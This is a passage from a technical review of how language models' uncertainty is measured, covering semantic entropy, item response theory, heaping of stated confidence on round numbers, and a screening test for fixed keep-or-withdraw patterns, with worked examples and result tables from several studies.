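Semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of samples in group c. It is zero when all samples agree. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example in which five samples from a very small Qwen model chose D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five samples.

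The grouping can also separate answers that agree. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia, several samples named Canberra but added different invented details. The grouping program treated them as different answers, so entropy was near its maximum. Extracting the short answer before grouping solved the problem.

Token probabilities take less computation because they require only one response. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers average either the probability of the most likely token or the entropy of the whole distribution over the response. This average depends largely on the form of the text. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that certainty in five reasoning models was higher for digits, symbols and punctuation than for ordinary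 words, and higher for the later pieces of a word than for its first piece.

Token probabilities can also be high when the answer is unsettled. A model that reasons at length may reach different conclusions on different attempts and give each one a probability near 100% when it writes it down. Mudgal reports a token entropy of zero even for the question that the model answered with D, A, B, D and C. That figure is doubtful, because a model that gave D a probability above 99.9% would choose it almost every time. The entropy probably didn't describe the distribution that produced the samples.

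### How hard the question is for others

The reference group for population difficulty can be people or models. If six of eight models get a question wrong, its difficulty is 0.75 for that group, but a different group could give a different figure.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its two-parameter version,

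P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. One unit above that, it is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3. The simpler Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination. If every language model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as the raw error rate does, so the theory is most useful when language models have answered different questions or when discrimination varies.

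*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, but it is hard to estimate because benchmarks have many questions and few models have taken them. When the researchers split their models in half and fitted each half separately, the 25 most discriminating questions on one benchmark kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. Extreme difficulty estimates are also uncertain. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) estimated difficulties from −2.06 to 5.67 using 29 models, and the highest value probably means little more than that hardly any of them answered correctly.

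Very low discrimination suggests that the question itself may be flawed. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many such questions had the wrong answer in the key. A question can also be hard for one particular model, which neither version of the theory accounts for. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for this, based on the distance between each model and each question on a fitted map.

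### Where the standards disagree

The standards sometimes agree and sometimes disagree on four mathematics problems from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3-8B each problem in its original wording and in seven rewordings, once each.

| Problem | Models that missed it | Correct option | Qwen3-8B's answer | Answers to the rewordings |
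|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest part when 64 is split 2:4:6 | 1 of 8 | D | D | All D |
| (x + 2)² when √(x + 2) = 2 | 1 of 8 | B | D | All B |
| z + 6/z for a certain complex number z | 6 of 8 | E | E | Two E, three A, two without an answer |
| A puzzle about a card on a checkerboard | 8 of 8 | B | A | Two A, two B, one C, two D |

Qwen3-8B's wrong answer to the square-root problem was a slip. The model was the only one of the eight to miss the problem, and it answered every rewording correctly. It also answered the complex-number problem correctly, but most other models failed, and its own answers changed with the wording. A hedge there would be reasonable, even though grading only by correctness would count it against the model.

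A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent when the model's default answer and 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer. Among Qwen and Llama models, larger models made about as many of these errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the other errors and 0.46 on the self-consistent ones. The low figure is almost inevitable, because 16 matching answers have an entropy of zero and no right answer can score lower. More informatively, the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true also did worse on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.76 on the others.

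Many of these errors are specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. Others come from widespread false beliefs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of just 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

High agreement can therefore be a poor guide to correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples, 50 for each question in each run. On four-option graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Stronger models make fewer errors but can repeat them just as consistently. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that the few mistakes frontier models made on an official law school admission test were identical in all five samples.

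Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the 32-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, that chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

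If a model doesn't hedge on a self-consistent error, that is therefore weak evidence that its doubt is formulaic. The model may hold a false belief in this case but still hedge whenever its answers are unsettled. Comparing its hedges with its intrinsic confidence, as well as with correctness, would show whether it does.

### Which signals follow population difficulty

Bao and colleagues tested how well different signals from one model track the difficulty of problems for other models. They used 500 problems from each of two mathematics datasets, HARP and E2H-AMC, and eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen, Phi, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and DeepSeek families. For each model under study (the "focal model"), they defined a problem's difficulty as the error rate of the other seven. Including the focal model's own errors would have created part of the correlation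 they were looking for.

They measured disagreement across seven rewordings as the share of the 21 answer pairs that did not match. For semantic entropy, they sampled seven more answers to the original wording. They also recorded solution length and several token measures. The table gives each signal's average rank correlation with population difficulty. A positive value means more doubt, or a longer solution, on harder problems.

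| Signal | HARP, all problems | E2H-AMC, all problems | HARP, right answers only | E2H-AMC, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Self-rated difficulty, 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.39 | | |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.39 | 0.29 | | |
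| Stated confidence, five labels | 0.29 | 0.34 | | |

In the columns for right answers, every signal except token entropy kept most of its correlation with difficulty. That correlation would have disappeared if the signals only separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Models wavered more on problems that were hard for other models, even when they solved them. Among wrong answers the correlations were much weaker, between 0.14 and 0.21 for the first four signals, perhaps because models fail mostly on hard problems, so the difficulty of those problems varies less.

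The models' own ratings, reported in the appendix, tracked difficulty better than token entropy did but less well than disagreement across rewordings or semantic entropy. The researchers asked for these ratings before the model solved the problem, so they show what a model can judge from reading it. Models also did better when asked how hard the problem was than when asked how likely they were to solve it. Their difficulty ratings evidently contained information that their stated confidence did not fully convey, although the two questions also used different scales.

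Small differences between the rows mean little, because the researchers had token entropy and solution length for all eight models but the other signals for only four or five. They also chose problems spread evenly over the range of difficulty, which tends to produce higher correlations than problems of mostly similar difficulty would.

The difficulty estimates are rough. With seven models, a problem can have only eight difficulty values. When the researchers split the reference group into two sets of four, the sets' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP. The full group's ranking correlated with human difficulty labels at 0.54 on E2H-AMC and 0.35 on HARP. This noise lowers every correlation in the table, so the true relationships are probably stronger.

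Disagreement across rewordings also tended to increase with question difficulty in reading comprehension, logic and general knowledge, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.48. But the general-knowledge questions came from six subjects, including abstract algebra, medicine and sociology. If disagreement was higher for algebra than for sociology, it could correlate with difficulty overall without distinguishing harder algebra problems from easier ones.

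### Doubt that follows the subject

This confound affects most tests of expressed doubt. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in an easy subject and gets 90 right, then answers 100 in a hard subject and gets 50 right. It hedges on 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, choosing at random within each subject. On average, the counts are:

| | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, not hedged | Right, hedged | Right, not hedged | Phi |
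|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy subject | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| Hard subject | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Both together | 26 | 34 | 34 | 106 | 0.19 |

For the pooled answers, phi is (26 × 106 − 34 × 34) / (60 × 140) = 1600 / 8400, or 0.19. Within each subject it is zero. The pooled correlation arises only because the subject with more errors also has more hedges. Sadi and colleagues found a phi of about this size for the hedges they coded, so differences between subjects alone could explain their result.

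The hedges are still somewhat useful to a reader who sees only the answers, since 43% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 24% of the unhedged ones. But a reader who knows each question's subject learns nothing more from the hedges.

The same thing happens with AUROC. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested confidence measures on four groups of questions involving sound, images and text, with accuracy ranging from about 40% to over 80%. When the model MiniCPM-O estimated the probability that its own answer was right, the pooled AUROC was 0.70, but the average within the four groups was 0.66. About a fifth of the measure's apparent skill above chance came from differences between the groups. This measure also beat a rival on pooled AUROC, although the rival did slightly better within groups.

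### Separating subject from item

The simplest remedy is to calculate phi or AUROC within each subject and average the results, but this requires enough errors in every subject. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, each of its five errors changes the hedge rate on wrong answers by 20 percentage points. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) had this problem when it calculated AUROCs for the stated confidence of 33 models in six domains. The overall scores were reproducible across random halves of the questions, but the pattern across domains within a single model was much less reproducible. The domains were also poor groupings, because AUROCs for two subjects in the same domain were no more alike across models than AUROCs for subjects in different domains.

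Shuffling the hedges within each subject avoids estimating a separate score for every subject. The analyst randomly reassigns each subject's hedges among that subject's questions, recalculates the pooled phi, and repeats this thousands of times. The shuffled values show how much correlation the subjects alone would produce. In the example they would average 0.19 and mostly fall between 0.07 and 0.31, so the observed 0.19 is no evidence that the hedges follow individual questions. Shuffling across all 200 questions would wrongly suggest that they do, because the shuffled values would then average zero and reach 0.19 less than 1% of the time.

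Suppose a different model has the same accuracy and the same number of hedges in each subject, but hedges on 5 of its 10 errors in the easy subject and 40 of its 50 in the hard one. Its pooled phi is 0.64, far higher than shuffling within subjects would be likely to produce.

Both remedies depend on the subject labels. If the label is as broad as "mathematics", a model that hedges on every geometry question will appear to be responding to individual questions. Question format also matters, because a model that guesses will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost no open ones.

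A text-only baseline can pick up such patterns without any labels. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would get wrong, using only each question's output from a sentence encoder, a small model that represents the topic and form of a text but holds little factual knowledge. The classifier had no information about Llama's answer or internal state, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the test questions came from different domains than the training questions. Most of the classifier's success on ParaRel had come from learning which domains Llama was bad at.

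Doubt that predicts errors no better than this baseline may carry no information beyond the question's wording. Seo and colleagues subtract the baseline's AUROC from that of the method under test and treat the difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This is only a rough guide, because AUROCs are not additive. A better test is to predict errors from the question's wording alone, then add the model's hedges or stated confidence and check whether predictions for new questions improve.

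Pishehvar and colleagues show how much such a control can change a result. On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted a small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. Simply multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.84 and 0.83. On the school word problems in GSM8K, semantic entropy scored 0.87, while the number of calculation steps in the reference solution scored 0.65. Semantic entropy therefore contained information about individual word problems that the number of steps did not.

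The tie on arithmetic is harder to interpret. Long sums are harder than short ones, so doubt that increases with the number of digits could come from a habit or from difficulty working out the answer. Text-only baselines can't separate the two when a question's appearance determines its difficulty. Separating them requires questions that look alike but differ in difficulty.

Beating a text-only baseline also doesn't show that a model has special information about itself. In one experiment from *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen and Llama models learned to predict from the question alone whether one of them would answer it correctly. Each predicted the other's success about as well as its own. A model's doubt can therefore be content-sensitive just because the model can identify hard questions, as another capable model could.

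## Fixed patterns in stated confidence

An analyst can find patterns in a model's stated confidence without grading its answers, by counting how often it gives each number. Language models show strong heaping on round numbers, as people do when they answer survey questions about money. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured this heaping in six models on 3,136 questions covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

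| Model | Most common value | Share of answers with it | Share with the top three values | Distinct values | Accuracy at the most common value | Accuracy overall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 85% | 81% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 | 79% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 | 83% | 79% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 | 76% | 72% | 0.80 |
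| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 | 79% | 78% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 | 71% | 68% | 0.74 |

The models used at most 28 of the 101 available confidence values, and three values covered 78% to 92% of their answers. The most common value was also a weak indicator of whether an answer was correct. When GPT-5.2 gave 95, it was right 85% of the time, only four percentage points above its overall accuracy. For the other models, the difference was between one and four points.

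The AUROCs suggest that such crude scores can still rank answers well, but two of them don't fit the rest of the table. Of every 1,000 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 684 had a confidence of 100 (about 540 right and 144 wrong), and the rest had lower scores (about 240 right and 76 wrong). A wrong answer with a score of 100 can at best tie with a right one. Even if the other 76 wrong answers had the lowest scores, the AUROC would be only 0.57, far below the reported 0.79. Repeating the calculation for each question set and averaging raises the limit only to about 0.62. Qwen3-30B's figures conflict in the same way. The paper's entropies are also too low for the shares of answers it reports. Gemini's shares imply at least 1.37 bits, but the paper gives 0.95. These conflicts are a reason to be cautious about the paper's exact figures.

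Other studies provide good evidence of the heaping itself. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models that assessed machine translations gave only multiples of 0.1. For *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Cacioli asked seven small models 524 trivia questions each. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95 or more on 92% of their answers.

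### What rounding hides

Heaping alone doesn't make expressions of uncertainty formulaic. Model B in the 100-question example reached an AUROC of 0.86 with only two confidence values. Rounding matters if it hides differences that the model could otherwise have expressed.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) describes a way to get more precise scores than the rounded numbers models write. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the other digits it could have written. The method averages the possible values, weighted by these probabilities. If the first digit has a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second is certain to be 5, the refined score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5, or 92.

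They applied this to Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. Its stated confidence had at most 12 distinct values on any task, while the refined scores had at least 630, but the average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Rounding had removed very little information about which answers were wrong, so a finer scale alone would not have made this model's confidence much more sensitive to the item.

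Rounding limited the choice of threshold. On a task of labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative, the model used eight confidence scores, and more than half of its answers had a score of exactly 95. Setting aside the 23.6% of answers with the lowest scores left the remaining answers 97.9% accurate. A user who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to move to the next threshold, which set aside 39.7% of answers. With the refined scores, setting aside 28.1% was enough.

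Confidence scores that cluster on a few values can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers set aside and measure the area under the curve. If a method has only a few thresholds, joining the points with straight lines credits it with results at thresholds that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods, one of which used agreement among four sampled answers and so had at most four distinct scores. That method ranked first with straight lines between the points (an area of 0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

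### Changing the scale

If heaping is a habit of writing certain numbers, it should persist when the scale changes. Dai and Wang repeated their test with other ranges. On a scale from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of answers were still multiples of five, compared with 89% to 97% on the usual scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, 58% to 68% of answers were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 available numbers are. On that scale, 9% to 21% of answers fell well outside the permitted range.

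Heaping was weaker on a 0–20 scale. GPT-5.2 gave multiples of five on 61% of general-knowledge questions, compared with 94% on the usual scale, and Llama 4 Maverick did so on 57%, compared with 89%. The models' knowledge had presumably not changed, so the format caused some of the heaping on the usual scale. Bruine de Bruin's experiments on people who answer "50%" support the same conclusion about survey questions.

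Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 led all six models to narrow their answers by more than the change of scale required, with the answers clustered near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's answers spanned about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and about 3 on the 60–100 scale. The span would have been about 5 points if the model had rescaled its answers in proportion, and would have stayed at about 12 if it had ignored the new limits.

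### A doubtful measure of efficiency

Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale because every model had its highest "metacognitive efficiency" on it. Psychologists use this ratio to compare how well people judge their own answers with how well they perform the task.

The denominator, d′, measures performance on a two-choice task without taking confidence into account. In *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention*, for example, people judged whether a target was oriented clockwise or counterclockwise. Someone who answers "clockwise" to 84% of the clockwise targets and 16% of the counterclockwise ones has a d′ of about 2, which is the distance between the two rates in standard-deviation units.

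The numerator, meta-d′, is calculated from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that a person with perfect self-judgement would need to give ratings as informative as those observed. Fleming and Lau explain in *How to measure metacognition* why meta-d′ should be compared with d′. Someone who guesses every answer is right only by luck and cannot tell by introspection which answers are right. A ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence ratings reflect all the information available to them. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d′ for AI systems where possible, but cites recent doubts about whether the ratio is independent of task performance and general overconfidence.

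Dai and Wang define d′ differently, as the distance between the share of right answers with confidence above a cutoff and the share of wrong answers above it. They define meta-d′ from the same two shares, so if both measures used the same cutoff, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would be 1 for every model. With different cutoffs, the ratio compares two summaries of the same confidence scores, and neither measures performance on the task.

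The published results point to the same problem. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its reported efficiency (meta-d′/d′) gives a d′ between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. On an unbiased two-choice task, those accuracies would give d′ values of about 0.9 and 1.8. The reported efficiency is therefore essentially meta-d′ divided by two.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) dropped the ratio in its third version for a related reason. Open-ended questions don't involve a two-choice decision from which to calculate d′, and calculating both terms of the ratio from the same table of confidence and correctness forces it close to 1.

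The case for the 0–20 scale then rests mainly on meta-d′, which averaged 1.59 on that scale and 1.51 on the 0–100 scale. Even this small gain may depend on the cutoffs for high confidence. The researchers rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and used cutoffs of 0.90 and 0.95. An answer above 0.90 is at least 91 on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and 5 on a 0–5 scale. On the 60–100 scale, an answer of 95 becomes 0.875 and counts as low. Comparing AUROCs for the unrounded scores on each scale would be fairer.

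### A screen for fixed patterns

Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, proposes a test to run before computing AUROC, calibration or any similar measure. Like clinical validity scales, the test checks for fixed patterns in the answers. It starts from a table of how many of a model's answers fall into each combination of correctness and confidence. Keeping an answer counts as high confidence, and withdrawing it counts as low.

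| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence (kept) | a | b |
| Low confidence (withdrawn) | c | d |

Three quantities follow from the table:

- L = b / (b + d), the share of wrong answers that the model keeps.
- Fp = c / (a + c), the share of right answers that it withdraws.
- RBS = Fp − (1 − L), the withdrawal rate on right answers minus the rate on wrong ones.

RBS is the difference in hedge rates from the 100-question example with its sign reversed, so a negative value is good. If a hedge counts as a withdrawal, model B has an L of 0.20, an Fp of 0.09 and an RBS of −0.71. Model A has an L of 0.70 and an Fp of 0.30, so its RBS is 0. A model that keeps every answer and one that withdraws every answer also have an RBS of 0. The three models with an RBS of 0 all have an AUROC of 0.5, but they differ in L and Fp.

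The screen then proceeds in order:

1. Remove the questions that the model declined to answer and any confidence values that the software filled in.
2. Check for blanket withdrawal, which means an Fp of at least 0.50.
3. Check for blanket confidence, which means an L of at least 0.95.
4. Check for inverted confidence, which means an RBS above 0.
5. If none of these patterns appears, check that the 95% interval for RBS lies entirely below 0, as it should if the model withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones.

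A model that passes all the checks is Valid. One that crosses a threshold in steps 2 to 4 is Invalid only if the lower end of that measure's 95% interval exceeds 0.40 for Fp, 0.90 for L, or 0 for RBS. A model is Indeterminate if the interval is too wide to meet this condition, or if the model shows no fixed pattern but fails step 5. The screen does not calculate a rate from fewer than ten answers.

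The share of answers that a model keeps is not enough to determine whether its stated confidence follows a fixed pattern. A model that gets 98% of questions right and withdraws every error and nothing else keeps 98% of its answers, even though it correctly judges which ones to keep.

### Why certifying blanket confidence takes 35 errors

Suppose a model keeps every wrong answer, so that L is 1. With only a few errors, this could easily happen by chance even if the model usually withdrew some of them. Cacioli uses the Wilson interval, which contains every underlying rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. For n errors and an observed rate of 1, the lower end of the interval satisfies

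(1 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / n

Dividing both sides by 1 − p and solving for p gives

p = n / (n + 3.84)

With 34 errors, p is 34/37.84, or 0.899, just below the required 0.90. With 35, it is 35/38.84, or 0.901. Certifying blanket confidence therefore requires at least 35 errors, and 35 is enough only if the model keeps all of them. If the model withdraws one, the minimum rises to 53. If the observed L is exactly 0.95, the minimum is 139.

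It takes about 700 questions to collect 35 errors from a model that is right 95% of the time, so formulaic confidence is harder to prove in more accurate models. Researchers can choose harder questions to collect more errors, but the finding then applies only to those questions.

### Testing the screen on known patterns

Cacioli simulated models whose response patterns were known in advance. Each model answered 500 questions and got either 40 or 150 wrong. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 simulations that ended in each verdict, in the order Valid, Indeterminate, Invalid.

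| Simulated habit | 40 errors | 150 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Keeps 97% of answers at random | 4 / 66 / 30 | 3 / 6 / 91 |
| Keeps 80% of answers at random | 3 / 95 / 2 | 2 / 95 / 3 |
| Keeps half of its answers at random | 2 / 46 / 51 | 3 / 45 / 52 |
| Keeps 90% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones | 77 / 23 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| Keeps 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

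Random habits rarely pass the screen. An earlier version lacked the fifth step and passed the 80% habit about half the time. A model that randomly keeps half of its answers has an expected Fp of 0.50, which is exactly the threshold, so whether it is rated Invalid or Indeterminate depends on chance.

The fifth row shows why an Indeterminate verdict should be interpreted cautiously. That model withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones, but with 40 errors the screen fails to detect this difference in 23% of simulations.

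### Verdicts on 20 models

The main test used 452 two-choice questions from a collection described in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026). The questions came from five tasks: learning invented words, judging factual claims, interpreting social situations, resolving ambiguous passages, and comparing quantities, such as 0.000999 and 0.00100. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right.

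Of the 20 models, 15 were Valid, four were Indeterminate and one was Invalid. The table shows four of the Valid models and all five of the others. Phi here measures the association between withdrawals and wrong answers.

| Model | Errors | L | Fp | Phi | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | too few errors | 0.95 | 0.03 | Invalid |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | Indeterminate |
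| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 27 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.08 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.08 | Indeterminate |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.08 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.31 | Valid |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.29 | Valid |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.19 | Valid |
| Gemma 3 1B | 138 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Valid |

DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, including 95% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking each withdrew only one wrong answer, which looks like blanket confidence, but neither made enough errors to confirm this. GPT-5.4 nano withdrew many answers, but was not detectably more likely to withdraw wrong ones than correct ones. An AUROC near 0.5 would not distinguish these patterns.

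A model can receive a Valid verdict even if its withdrawals only weakly track whether its answers are right. Phi ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 among the 15 models that passed, so their withdrawals accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in correctness. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew three answers, all of them wrong, and kept its other 27 errors, so its warnings were reliable but rare. GPT-5.4 withdrew 11 of its 28 errors but also 53 right answers, so most of its warnings were false alarms.

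The verdicts are also not very stable. When Cacioli repeatedly ran the screen on random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models kept their original verdict at least 90% of the time. He settled some of the rules, including the fifth step, after seeing these data, and nobody has yet tested the final rules on new keep-or-withdraw data.

### Could differences between tasks explain the results?

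The screen pools five tasks of unequal difficulty. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard subject, pooling alone produced a phi of 0.19, and several of the Valid models have a phi of about 0.19 or lower.

A partial check suggests that pooling the five tasks did not inflate the results in general. For 13 of the models, Cacioli reports the difference in withdrawal rates between wrong and right answers averaged over the five tasks, and differences between tasks cannot inflate this average. Its mean across these models is 0.20, compared with 0.19 when the tasks are pooled.

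The results for individual models are less clear. GPT-5.4 nano's difference falls from 0.105 to 0.05, so differences between tasks may account for about half of its already weak sensitivity. Claude Sonnet 4.6's difference rises from 0.25 to 0.39. Much of that rise comes from the quantity-comparison task, where it made only two errors and withdrew both. Each task counts equally in the average, so those two errors have as much influence as the 13 it made in the word-learning task.

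Each task also contains several types of question. On six trick questions in the word-learning task, 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, withdrew none of their answers and bet on all of them. Questions like these lower a model's measured sensitivity, while a question type that is hard and likely to prompt withdrawals would raise it. Shuffling each model's withdrawals within each question type would show how much of the pooled phi comes from differences between question types.

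### Response patterns created by software

The first version of *Screen Before You Interpret* reported a correlation of −0.80 between DeepSeek-R1 keeping an answer and being right, which suggested that the model's confidence was inversely related to its accuracy. Version 2, released in November 2026, withdraws this finding and replaces both the first version and two companion papers.

The false result came from a sixth task of 72 open questions, 71 of which R1 declined to answer. The testing software recorded nearly every refusal as an answer that R1 had kept and bet on, and the grading program marked the refusals wrong. The data therefore showed dozens of highly confident errors that R1 had not made. Because R1 also withdrew most of its right answers on the other tasks, its confidence looked inverted.

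The grading program for the same task was also faulty. It compared strings of text, so it could reject a right answer that used different notation, such as a subscript in the formula for water. Of the 168 answers it marked wrong across all models, 83 were right. Cacioli therefore left the task out of the main analysis. Version 2 also drops the claim that the screen predicts how well confidence filters out errors, because the evidence for it came from the same responses as the verdicts.

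A similar error affected the first version of *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, which is based on up to 1,500 general-knowledge questions per model. When the software could not find a number in a response, it filled in 50. It did this for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's answers. The model's AUROC was 0.53 with these invented values and 0.80 without them.

The size of that drop can be estimated from the share of genuine scores. Only about 35% were genuine, so about 12% of the comparisons between a right and a wrong answer involved two genuine scores. Accuracy was about 90% with or without the invented scores, so they carried no information, and comparisons involving them came out even on average. The expected AUROC is 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.50, or about 0.54.

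The corrected verdicts are still somewhat uncertain. The public data for the five two-choice tasks include the models' recorded choices but not the text of their responses, so other researchers cannot check whether the software filled in any of those choices too.

### Where to draw the line between high and low

A decision to keep or withdraw an answer fits the screen's table directly. With a number from 0 to 100, the analyst must first choose a cut point and count everything at or above it as high. This choice can determine the verdict. The overconfident version of model B, for instance, gives 90% to the answers it hedges and 99% to the rest, so a cut point of 95 separates the two groups, while a cut point of 90 counts every answer as high.

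| Cut point | L | Fp | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Indeterminate, because 30 errors are too few |
| 95 | 0.20 | 0.09 | Valid |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Invalid |

The first verdict would also be Invalid with ten times as many questions in the same proportions. All three correctly describe what would happen if someone used that cut point to decide which answers to trust.

Real models show the same pattern. In the atlas data, the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of questions. Cacioli found that 24 of the 33 models were Invalid with a cut point of 50, because they hardly ever gave a lower number. With a cut point of 90 or 95, 28 or 29 were Valid. At 100 the result reversed again, because most right answers fell below the cut. A rule such as "check every answer below 50%" would flag almost no answers from most of these models, even though a higher threshold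 would separate some of their errors from their right answers.

A model can pass at one cut point even if its scores are not useful overall. Gemma 3 12B was Valid at a cut point of 95 and had an AUROC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. Its answers at or above 95 were right more often than those below, but on at least one side of the cut, higher scores must have tended to go with wrong answers. Trying several cut points also gives an uninformative score more chances to pass by luck. Cacioli recommends choosing one cut point in advance, preferably the threshold that users will apply.

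AUROC doesn't depend on a confidence threshold, but it can improve for more than one reason. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* compares successive models on questions that the older one got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B had an AUROC of 0.77, up from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B. It correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had confidently gotten wrong, and on the rest its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma 3's. Most of the improvement in AUROC came from Gemma 4 making fewer confident errors.

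Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of such errors by Opus 4.1, but confidence fell from 89 to 81 on the questions it still got wrong and from 86 to 78 on those it corrected. Opus 4.5 was evidently more cautious about questions that its predecessor had found hard, whether or not it answered them correctly. This is consistent with the model expressing more doubt on harder questions, although a general shift towards caution could also have contributed.

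### When the way of asking changes

Results from one way of asking models for their confidence may not hold for another. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking failed a test in which they had to keep or withdraw their answers, but when they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, their AUROCs were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.75. Three Gemma 3 models passed the keep-or-withdraw test, but their stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. Across all 20 models, Cacioli found almost no relationship between the two results (rank correlation −0.07).

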